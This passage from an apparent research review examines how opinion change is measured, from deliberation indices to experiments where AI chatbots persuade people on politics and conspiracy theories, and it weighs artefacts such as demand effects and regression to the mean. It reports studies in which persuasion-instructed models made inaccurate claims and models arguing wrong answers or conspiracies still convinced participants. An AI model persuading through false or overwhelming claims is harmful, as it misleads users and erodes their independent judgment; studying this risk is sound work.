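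There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The analysis includes only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, and the rest may have responded differently. Researchers also write new statements for each topic, usually after long interviews and a study of media coverage. Flechtner (2025) warns in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* that the lack of a standard procedure makes scores harder to compare. A change in scores within one forum is therefore more informative than a difference between two forums.

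Even a fairly high score may mean little by itself. If two people answer at random, the correlation between their responses to the statements will usually be near zero, and the correlation between their rankings may be too. The pair then looks consistent because the two correlations are close together. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated groups that answered at random and found average scores of about 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. He calculated the correlations differently from the nineteen-forum study, so these figures may not apply directly to that study, but its method has the same weakness. Veri proposes adjusting the score for pairs in which both correlations are below 0.2. In his simulations, this lowered the random groups' averages to 0.13 and −0.09. The formula as printed would raise their scores, so he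 presumably used a different version. The adjustment made little difference in five real cases. For example, the rise in score for a citizens' panel in Winterthur shrank only from 0.33 to 0.30.

### Connecting one reason with another

A third measure, integrative complexity, comes from psychology. Trained coders grade the structure of what someone has said or written, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. They look for differentiation, which is recognising more than one perspective or aspect of the issue, and integration, which is connecting them.

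If Ruth writes only that ranked-choice voting stops votes being wasted, she gets a low grade. She gets a higher grade if she adds that the ballot is harder to fill in. She gets a high grade only if she relates the two points, such as by arguing that the harder ballot is worthwhile in a crowded race for mayor but pointless when only two candidates are standing.

This comes closer to weighing reasons than a count does. In argument repertoire, two unconnected reasons earn as many points as two that Ruth has balanced against each other. Cappella and colleagues thought such coherence could plausibly be part of their measure, but they left it out because coders can grade it only when people give at least two arguments and elaborate on them, which few do in a survey. A high grade also doesn't show that a view is right or even sincere.

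### Are these just measures of education?

The most obvious objection is that educated and articulate people will score well regardless of how much they have considered the issue. The people who score highest on argument repertoire are better educated, which supports both the measure and the objection. Someone who types slowly or dislikes writing may also give one reason when she has four.

The rule about relevance may add to the problem. Stromer-Galley cites David Dutwin's finding that citizens in a deliberation supported their opinions mostly with personal stories and seldom with books, newspapers or speeches. A coder looking for arguments familiar from public debate could easily overlook a reason given as a story about someone's grandmother at the polling station.

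Experiments answer this objection fairly well. Ruth's education doesn't change during a ten-minute chat, so it alone can't explain why her score rose. Random assignment also makes the groups similar in education. But articulate people may still gain more points from the same conversation because they are better at putting what they heard into words.

The DRI should be less vulnerable, since participants only respond to statements and rank options. Niemeyer and colleagues found that education, age and gender were not strongly related to people's scores. In *Fostering Reasoning in the Politically Disengaged*, Veri (2024) compared people who seldom or never vote with regular voters, using data from 45 participants in three four-day Swiss citizens' panels on climate change. The infrequent voters' average score rose from 0.03 to 0.37, while the regular voters' rose from 0.22 to 0.32. By the end,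 the groups did not differ significantly. The sample is small, but the initial gap would probably have persisted if the index mainly rewarded people who were already at ease with politics.

### Stated reasons and real ones

People may also give reasons that played no part in forming their opinion. Ruth might move to 60 because she liked the chatbot's manner, then look for an argument to justify the move, and she would get a point for that argument. Or she might have a real reason that she can't express. Zaller came to suspect that this was true of many political opinions.

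Neither argument repertoire nor integrative complexity can rule this out, though their defenders can say that they were never meant to. Cappella and colleagues present argument repertoire as a measure of the quality of an opinion, and someone who can state the case on both sides is better informed than someone who can't, however she arrived at her view. This is a sound defence of the measure, but it means a higher score is not evidence about what changed Ruth's answer.

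The DRI seems more promising here because it doesn't depend on people explaining themselves. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that the logic connecting considerations with preferences may be intuitive, and they look for it in the pattern of answers. But people can produce the same pattern by rationalising. Lena raised her group's score by bringing her considerations into line with a ranking she never changed. She may have discovered what she really cared about, or she may have been looking for a respectable defence of the present system, and the score would be the same either way. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that good deliberation should counteract such motivated reasoning, because participants have to take account of every relevant consideration, not only the convenient ones. That is a reason to expect less rationalising in a well-run forum, but the index can't show whether there was less.

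They also argue that conformity should lower the index, since people who give in to the group will agree more about preferences without agreeing more about considerations. But conformity can raise the index when people begin by agreeing more about considerations than about preferences, as the Daintree jurors did. If Lena had kept her original responses to the statements and copied Ruth's ranking, the three gaps would have been 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the DRI would have risen from 0 to 0.27. The researchers have two better replies. Participants answered in private, so they had nothing to gain by pretending to agree. Pairs who continued to disagree about both considerations and preferences also became more consistent, which conformity wouldn't explain.

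### Learning the list

Finally, people can memorise reasons. A student preparing for a debate can learn four arguments for each side and get a high argument repertoire score on a question she has never cared about. The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki similarly says that high scorers may be people who like debates.

Asking for reasons on the other side helps somewhat. If a chatbot argues only for ranked-choice voting, Ruth will pick up reasons in favor, and any new objection she gives must have come from somewhere else, perhaps her own thinking. But a chatbot that presents both sides can give her reasons for both. Kuhn pressed people for evidence and for answers to counterarguments, which would be harder to prepare for, but Cappella and colleagues dropped this step so that they could use the measure in surveys. A high score for integrative complexity is a little harder to get by repeating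 the chatbot, because Ruth has to connect her reasons, but she could memorise a sentence that connects them too.

A high DRI is harder to reach by memorising answers, because the score depends on dozens of responses and on how they compare with everyone else's. People can still learn from a common source which considerations and preferences belong together without seeing why, much as Converse described. Niemeyer and colleagues considered whether forum participants might unconsciously adopt a framework from the experts. They thought this was unlikely to explain their results, because the framework would have to be comprehensive and very persuasive, and participants hear from advocates on different sides. They added that accepting an expert's framework after reflecting on it would not be wrong.

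Their answer is reasonable for a citizens' jury but much less reassuring for an experiment in which hundreds of people talk separately with the same chatbot. If the chatbot tells all of them that people who worry about wasted votes should want ranked ballots and people who want a quick count should keep the present system, the participants' answers could become more consistent with one another even though none of them had heard a second opinion.

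## How far do conversations with AI move reported opinions?

Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure how far people's ratings move, and they seldom count people's reasons or test their knowledge. A ten-minute conversation can have a large effect on these ratings. The standard experiment combines the before-and-after design with a control group. Everyone rates how strongly they agree with a statement, often from 0 to 100. The treatment group then exchanges messages with a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for each person's first rating.

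### Switching sides and moving along the scale

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10. It could also mean that four people in five stayed where they were and the fifth moved by 50. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* therefore uses two measures. A belief switch happens when someone ends up on the other side of the midpoint. A belief shift is the number of points by which someone moves towards the AI's position:

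belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

Here a is 1 if the AI argues for the statement and −1 if it argues against it. Ruth's move from 40 to 60 is both a switch and a shift of 20, while a move from 49 to 51 would be a switch with a shift of only 2.

Participants in this study read single AI messages rather than having conversations. They switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, became surer of a view they shared with the AI in 28.7%, and became less sure of an opposing view in 9.0%. Counting only switches would have missed nearly two-thirds of the cases in which people moved towards the AI.

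The two measures can also produce different results. Messages in a very confident tone shifted ratings further than hesitant ones, but they didn't make people significantly more likely to switch. Some people who seemed to resist the AI had misread its position. Participants misidentified which side the AI was on in about a tenth of cases. When the researchers used the side participants thought the AI was on, the share moving against it fell from 19.3% to 12.2%.

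### Facts, and the appearance of facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the standard experiment with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Their ratings moved by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the AI's position. With the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, these figures rose to 15.9 and 26.5 points.

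Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, conversation moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). By these figures, reading alone moved opinions about 7 points and conversation about 10, so most of the effect doesn't require back-and-forth. The extra 3 points may come partly from length, since a nine-minute conversation has room for more arguments than a 200-word message.

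The researchers also randomly varied the instructions they gave the models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values and drawing out the participant's views at length before arguing were both less effective than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, though many people had feared it would make AI far more persuasive.

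Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. The claims didn't have to be true. Overall, 81% were accurate, but when the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since telling one model to make up evidence didn't make it more persuasive. The errors may just be a by-product of producing so many claims.

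This finding doesn't hold for every newer model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that the same instruction to use information made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok somewhat more persuasive. But it reduced GPT-5's effect on the share of people taking the AI's side from about 20 percentage points to 11, which suggests that facts aren't the only thing that persuades people.

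Participants in the UK study may have taken the number of factual claims a model made as a sign that its case was strong, rather than weighing the evidence. The most persuasive model made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and few people could assess that many in nine minutes. Judging the case by the number of claims would be closer to deference than to persuasion by reasons.

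### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's support for a candidate, which they might hold more firmly than a view on policy. The study covered elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in late summer 2024, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of them. Scientific American gives the other samples as about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

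The effects in the United States were small. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, although Science News reverses the two figures. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. The article also cites David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, who estimates that about one in 10 participants in those two countries reported a change in voting intention, and one in 25 in the United States.

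Most of the Americans whose reported opinions shifted didn't change their vote. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not how they see their own. If she is right, many of these shifts resemble narrow concessions. A Trump supporter might accept that Harris has a sensible child care policy, move the slider a little, and still vote for Trump.

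### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

A 10-point effect would mean less if any competent person could produce it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters, on ten UK policy questions. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the questions, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and earned bonuses for doing well.

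| Persuader | Average effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

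AI was also better at getting people to switch sides. Among those who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with the different groups of people. Some might have switched without any persuasion, but random assignment means this can't explain AI's lead.

Much of that lead seems to come from speed. The models wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

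The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking with a person or a machine, so a label can't have made people trust the AI more. Participants could still have trusted whoever sounded better informed. They were poor at spotting errors. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether people respond to each claim, wait for the one that suits them, or treat a long list as proof of a good case.

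In a final experiment, participants talked about the charity Save the Children and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, while AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Participants who donate give up money, so politeness explains donations less convincingly than it explains changes in slider ratings. But a participant might give away 50 pence because refusing felt awkward after ten minutes on the subject, without thinking any better of the charity. We also can't assume that whatever changes ratings changes behaviour, since *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that effects on the two were uncorrelated across its experimental conditions.

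### How long the effects last

The most striking evidence that the effects last comes from an older study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 in another. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, against 2.4% of the control group.

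The researchers asked participants in the first experiment about their beliefs again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant decline in the effect. About 14% of people didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs.

Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. On a list of 15, the treatment group's average dropped by about 3 points while the control group's rose by 1.6, and most of the drop remained two months later. This is one sign of a changed belief, since someone who learns why one cover-up is implausible should become more doubtful about others. But participants could also have lowered all their ratings because they guessed that the researchers disapproved of conspiracy theories.

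Political opinions have proved less stable. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had Claude argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support for this and two related policies rose by 0.363 on a five-point scale, or about 9 points out of 100. Five weeks later, 57% of the effect (0.206) remained. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had almost the same effect at both times, so the chatbot's effect wasn't unusually durable.

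The researchers also counted how many people supported the tuition policy at all. By that measure, the effect fell from 15.5 percentage points to 6.9, so 45% of it remained. Switches may fade faster because many people who cross the midpoint end up close to it, and a small shift can take them back across. But the margins of error are wide, so the difference between 57% and 45% could be due to chance. About a third of participants had also dropped out by the later measurement.

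| Study | Subject | Time until follow-up | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Benefits for undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | UK policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US sample | Presidential candidates | About a month | About a third |
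| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

The figure of a third comes from News Central TV. In the last study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders. They also detected no effect on donations when they gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted so much better than the effect on policy support because a conspiracy theory is a factual claim that may depend on a few pieces of evidence. If the AI answers those, there may be little left to bring the belief back. Support for a policy depends on many considerations, and people keep hearing about them from the news and their friends. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differed in their participants, models and questions.

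### What a lasting change can rule out

In discussing their follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that someone who moves a slider to be polite has little reason to give the same answer months later, and that lasting effects are also hard to explain by inattention. I would accept that for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't explain the 11 that disappeared. Those could have reflected politeness, or sincere changes of opinion that faded as people forgot the arguments or heard the other side.

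People might also remember their last answer and repeat it to be consistent. A control group doesn't solve this, because only people whose answers changed have a new answer to remember. Memory could explain some of the stability after ten days, but it is a poor explanation after ten months. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* made it especially easy to be consistent by marking people's earlier rating on the scale while they gave the second one.

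Persistence is much weaker evidence against deference, because a belief taken on trust can last as long as one based on reasons. Other evidence on deference is mixed. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, which suggests that trust matters, but people with minimal trust in it still moved by roughly 10 points. Chen and colleagues had the chatbot introduce itself to some participants as an AI and to others as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso, and found no detectable difference between the two groups.

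Arguments also seem to move reported opinions more than simply telling people they are wrong. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Conversations that answered their specific claims reduced their confidence more than a simple statement that the claims were incorrect. This is evidence that people don't just accept the AI's verdict, but it doesn't show that they followed the argument, since a detailed answer may also seem more trustworthy than a bare one. Detailed answers can also mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models told to argue for a conspiracy theory substantially raised belief in it among people who had been uncertain.

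A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), came closer to measuring what people retain. Participants discussed free trade or a legal market in kidneys with GPT-3.5, and some change in their attitudes was still detectable after 18 weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed more in the AI's direction, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. Participants may have understood the reasons, drawn a conclusion and then forgotten the reasons, or the reasons may never have mattered much. Testing their understanding straight after the conversation would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

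### Ratings without reasons

Few of these experiments include such a test. The expert study asked people how much they felt they had learned, but didn't quiz them. Costello and colleagues collected people's detailed reasons for each conspiracy belief and gave them to the AI to answer. Their follow-up two months later repeated the ratings but didn't ask for reasons again, which could have shown whether people had dropped the evidence the AI had rebutted.

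Studies also often measure people only once, right after a single conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026) addresses this with a dataset of people who discussed the same topic with a chatbot over four weeks. Single conversations may also be a poor guide to the effects of ordinary use. In Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument.

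Some of the missing evidence may be fairly easy to get from the 2025 UK study. Participants wrote down the reasons for their view before the conversation and explained any change afterwards. Researchers could count the reasons in both texts and check how many of the new ones came from the model. They would still need another test of whether participants understood those reasons, and participants never had to argue for the side they rejected.

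## Could the shift come from the way people are questioned?

Some of the change in people's ratings may be an artefact, meaning that it comes from how the ratings are measured. Ruth's slider could go from 40 to 60 because she guessed what the researchers wanted, because her first answer happened to be unusually low, or because she now reads the question differently. An artefact can also hide a change in belief, for example if she stays near 40 to look consistent.

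The best evidence on these possibilities concerns conspiracy beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why the debunking conversations in their 2024 study had worked so well. The procedure was much the same as in that study. An AI model restated each participant's theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence before and after the conversation.

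In the first experiment, which involved 1,290 people and GPT-4, the researchers changed one feature at a time:

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points | Largest loss of effect that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 | – |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | 17% |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated their belief before explaining their evidence at length | 10.3 | 45% |
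| Overt | Participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 54% |
| Adversarial | The instructions described the exchange as a debate | 11.9 | 34% |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 | 34% |
| Concise | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 | 19% |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 97% |

Only No Facts differed from the baseline by more than chance could plausibly explain. But most versions had about 130 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. The last column shows the most that each change could have reduced that effect, within the margin of error. The Overt result, for example, is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about half.

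The second experiment had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2. Some had the full conversation, some read a single message tailored to their belief, and the rest formed a control group.

### Regression to the mean

If researchers select people because they gave an extreme answer, the group's next answers will tend to be less extreme even if nothing has happened in between. This is regression to the mean. Some of those people gave a high answer partly by chance, perhaps because they had just watched a documentary, and chance is unlikely to push them all the same way twice. The expected size of the effect is:

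expected second score = population average + reliability × (first score − population average)

Reliability here is the correlation between people's first and second answers when nothing has happened to change them. The formula assumes that the average and spread of answers in the whole population stay the same. Suppose the population averages 50, the researchers select people who scored 80, and the reliability is 0.8. The expected second score is 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74. A chatbot that had no effect on these people would seem to have reduced their belief by 6 points.

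Costello and colleagues had reason to worry about this, because they kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. The control group met the same condition but talked about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their average belief fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 for those who discussed their theory, so this problem can explain only a small part of the larger drop. The control group's fall was probably small because the cut-off removed only about one in nine of the people who had named a theory, so those who remained weren't very unusual. They also answered twice in one sitting and could remember what they had said.

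The first experiment had no such control group, so its figures probably include about a point of the same drift. Regression to the mean is a greater danger when a study reports how far its most extreme participants moved without comparing them with equally extreme people in a control group.

### Conceding a reason and keeping the theory

The sentence that participants rated could contain their own evidence. Suppose someone believes NASA staged the moon landings and cites the flag that seemed to wave. The AI restates this as "NASA staged the moon landings, as the waving flag shows", then explains that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. The participant accepts the explanation and lowers the rating from 85 to 60 because part of the sentence now looks wrong. The researchers would count this concession about the flag as 25 points of lost belief, even though the participant may be as sure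 as ever that NASA staged the landings.

In the Abstracted Summary version, the researchers told the summarising model to leave out specific evidence unless it was integral to the theory. If narrow concessions had produced the original effect, the fall should have been smaller in this version. It was slightly larger than in the baseline, though the difference could be due to chance.

Spelling out their evidence might also distort people's first rating, by making them more confident or by making them notice how little they know. To test this, the Belief-First version asked participants for their rating before this step. They started at about the same level as the others (82.5 against 80.5), and their belief fell by about as much.

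Both checks are weaker than they look. The standard instructions already told the model not to focus on the evidence, so the Abstracted Summary version may have removed little of it. In the Belief-First version, participants first answered a question that also invited them to give reasons. Still, the narrow-concession explanation is hard to reconcile with these results. If the usual sentences contained much evidence, removing it should have made a difference, and if they contained little, participants had little in the sentence to concede.

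A participant might also lower the rating of a statement that contains no evidence, just to acknowledge losing the argument. Neither check tests for this. Better evidence of a change in belief is that 23.1% of those who began above the midpoint in the second experiment ended below it after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Someone who still believes a theory after giving up one argument for it has no reason to rate it as more likely false than true. Some participants who moved less may have made only a narrow concession.

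### Answering to please

A control group doesn't remove demand effects, because only the people who hear their theory rebutted get a strong hint of what the researchers want.

Researchers can test for demand effects by telling some participants what result they expect. If participants want to please the researchers, the measured effect should grow. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tried this with more than 12,000 people and five well-known political science designs. In one, participants chose between news stories from different outlets. Some first read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, while others read the opposite prediction. On average, revealing the hypothesis did not move the results towards it.

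The researchers then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and about 5 in another. It made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company. Some people can evidently produce the desired result, but they seem not to do so without a bonus.

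To estimate a worst case, Mummolo and Peterson looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. Among them, the next experiment's effect was 6 points larger, though that difference could be due to chance. If the difference was real and came entirely from people wanting to please the researchers, demand effects would raise a typical result from about 18 points to 21. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, the economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately changed what participants thought the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks. Their estimated limits on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which would also be about 3 points on Ruth's scale.

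Inattention may partly explain these results. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays an objection from a researcher named Sood, who thinks participants may fail to help the researchers only because they aren't paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson partly agree, since many of their participants could not pick the hypothesis out of a list minutes after reading it. This makes their findings less reassuring for research on AI persuasion, because someone who has been typing replies to a chatbot has presumably noticed which side it is arguing for.

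The same point limits what the Overt version can show. Belief fell by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, which is no sign of a demand effect. But people in the baseline must soon have worked out what the AI was trying to do, so the warning added little. It may also have made some participants wary, which could have cancelled out any wish to please.

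The No Facts version is a better test, although the researchers designed it for another purpose. The model still had to present the theory clearly as false, so participants had much the same hint about the expected answer. It could not use evidence, so it used analogies, stories and appeals to emotion, such as asking believers in a 9/11 plot to think of the victims' families. Belief fell by only 3.8 points, and some of that was probably regression to the mean. If politeness had produced most of the 10.9-point fall in the baseline, it should have produced a similar fall here.

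There are two reasons for caution. When participants explained their reactions, 13% of those in the No Facts group indicated that the AI hadn't really disagreed with them, compared with 7.5% of the rest, so the hint was a little weaker for that group. Politeness may also depend on the quality of the argument. People might feel obliged to concede something to someone who has answered their points one by one, but not to someone who compares their theory to a game of telephone.

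### Wanting to look consistent

People's wish to look consistent can make a change seem to last, but it can also keep them close to their first answer. In *Just the Facts*, the second question even began by reminding participants what they had suggested at the start. This pressure to be consistent would make the AI seem less persuasive than it was.

Researchers can measure such a bias by asking only a random subset of participants the first question. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, did this with six political science experiments, each repeated in three samples. Measuring people's views twice shrank the estimated effect in 16 of the 18 cases, by about 20% on average. If the same were true of AI conversations, a measured effect of 10 points would correspond to a true effect of 12.5. An earlier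 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found no significant difference.

The wish to look consistent may not cause this shrinkage. If it did, effects should shrink most when the second question closely follows the first, because that is when people best remember their first answer. But Jordan and colleagues found that the distance between the questions hardly mattered and that, if anything, effects shrank slightly more when the questions were further apart. They still recommend asking twice, because it roughly halved the margin of error.

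Participants' wish to be consistent could also inflate the measured effect of a conversation. Someone who has typed "good point" to the AI might lower their belief rating to match. The Single Message version in the second *Just the Facts* experiment helps to test this, because its participants read one message and never replied. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. Relative to the control group, the single message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation, with a margin of error from 58% to 101%. What participants said during the conversation therefore can't explain most of the effect.

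### Reading the scale differently

Subtracting one rating from another assumes that the question and the scale meant the same thing both times. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976), in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs*, questioned this assumption in research on programmes meant to improve organisations. They distinguished three kinds of change:

- **Alpha change** is real movement along a scale whose meaning stays fixed.
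- **Beta change** is a recalibrated scale. Before the chat, Ruth might take 100 to mean the best voting system imaginable, and afterwards take it to mean clearly better than the present one. She could then move from 40 to 60 with no change in her opinion.
- **Gamma change** is a redefined concept. Someone might start out using "the government let 9/11 happen" to cover both a deliberate plot and gross incompetence. If the AI makes them separate the two, they may rate the statement lower while still believing everything they believed before about incompetence.

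A control group doesn't solve this problem either. Researchers can check for beta change by asking people afterwards how they would now rate the view they held at the start. If Ruth says 55, only 5 of her 20 points are real movement on the scale as she now understands it. But she may misremember her earlier view, or exaggerate how far she has come. Researchers can also have people rate a few fixed examples both times, such as a short description of a voter who likes ranked ballots but finds them slow to fill in. If Ruth places this voter higher the second time, her scale has probably moved. Gamma change is harder to detect, and researchers may have to ask people to explain what they think the statement means.

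Costello and colleagues used neither of these checks for beta change, but their scale makes it less likely. Its main points were labeled, from "Definitely false" through "Uncertain" to "Definitely true", and people who cross from one side of "Uncertain" to the other are unlikely to have changed only how they read the numbers. Gamma change remains possible because the AI's restatements were short, and a sentence such as "The JFK assassination involved more complexity than the official narrative" can mean several things.

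### Were people following reasons or trusting the AI?

Even a real change in belief could be deference to the AI, so Costello and colleagues also looked at why people changed their ratings. After the first experiment, they asked participants whose ratings had fallen what they found persuasive. These participants mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. This is some evidence that reasons persuaded them, but the question asked what was persuasive about "the AI's comments", which steers people towards talking about content. People's explanations also didn't always match their ratings. Some whose rating had dropped slightly denied having been persuaded, while some whose rating hadn't moved said the AI was persuasive.

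As in the 2024 study, trust in AI strengthened the effect but wasn't necessary for it. When the researchers combined their second experiment with the two from 2024 (2,594 people in total), each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about 2.1 points to the effect. People with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average) moved 10.7 points more than the control group, and people with fairly high trust moved 17.4 points more.

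*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which all 955 participants talked with GPT-4o. The researchers told some that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert", which many took to mean a person. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points under either label. This suggests that AI has no special authority, but it doesn't rule out deference, because people may defer to experts just as readily.

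The content of the conversations is consistent with both explanations. Belief fell further when the model's first message relied more on evidence and rebuttal, and also when it relied more on citing experts and sources. Attempts to build rapport made no detectable difference. Someone who accepts that steel weakens in a fire because a government institute measured the temperature is partly reasoning and partly trusting the institute. The No Facts version removed specific facts, sources and logical argument together, so it can't show which of them people needed.

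Wrong explanations can also convince people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. For some participants, the AI always argued for the wrong answer. When nobody told participants which answers were correct, this AI persuaded them 48% of the time, while one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Conversations were much more persuasive than the AI's answer alone, so participants were responding to the explanations as well as to the AI's authority, but they evidently couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. The questions were hard and participants had started out close to guessing, so the result may not apply to theories that people believe firmly.

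### Beyond conspiracy beliefs

Regression to the mean is no longer a serious explanation for the shift in conspiracy beliefs, and demand effects and narrow concessions are unlikely to account for most of it. For political opinions, regression is equally easy to rule out if the study has a control group, but the other artefacts are harder to dismiss.

Demand effects matter more when the measured effect is small. Taking 3 points off a 13-point effect leaves most of it, but could remove most or all of the effect of the chatbots that argued for Harris or Trump in 2024, which moved opposing voters by only about 2 to 4 points. Mummolo and Peterson make a similar exception for studies of very small effects. Demand effects are less likely to explain the larger shifts in Canada and Poland. Costello and colleagues note that the AI became much less persuasive there when the researchers kept it from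 using facts, which would be surprising if voters were mainly being polite.

Narrow concessions are also easier to make in politics, where voters can grant the other side a point without changing sides. Political researchers usually write the statements themselves, so the statements don't include a participant's own evidence. That removes the problem the Abstracted Summary version addressed, but it doesn't remove the temptation to use the slider to admit losing a point.

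Gamma change may be the most serious of these problems for opinions on unfamiliar policies, because a conversation about such a policy often teaches people what it is. Suppose Ruth first thought that ranked-choice voting let some people vote twice, and the chatbot explained that it doesn't. Her 40 and her 60 are then ratings of two different systems. Her new answer is better informed, but the 20-point difference doesn't measure how much more she likes the system she first had in mind.

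## Do people learn facts, or only feel better informed?

Ruth's conversation may have taught her what ranked-choice voting is, or only made her feel that she knows. Researchers can study this using three measures. Tested knowledge is her score on factual questions, ideally corrected for lucky guesses. Confidence is how sure she is that she understands the issue. Self-reported learning is how much she thinks the conversation taught her.

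How much a person learns can differ from how much better informed she feels. Suppose Ruth could have either of two conversations with a chatbot. In one, it gives her a pleasant, easy-to-follow overview with little detail. In the other, it takes her through the count in a real election, and she keeps discovering that she had misunderstood something.

| | Before | After the pleasant overview | After the difficult count |
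|---|---|---|---|
| Tested knowledge (out of 10) | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Self-reported learning (1–7) | – | 6 | 3 |

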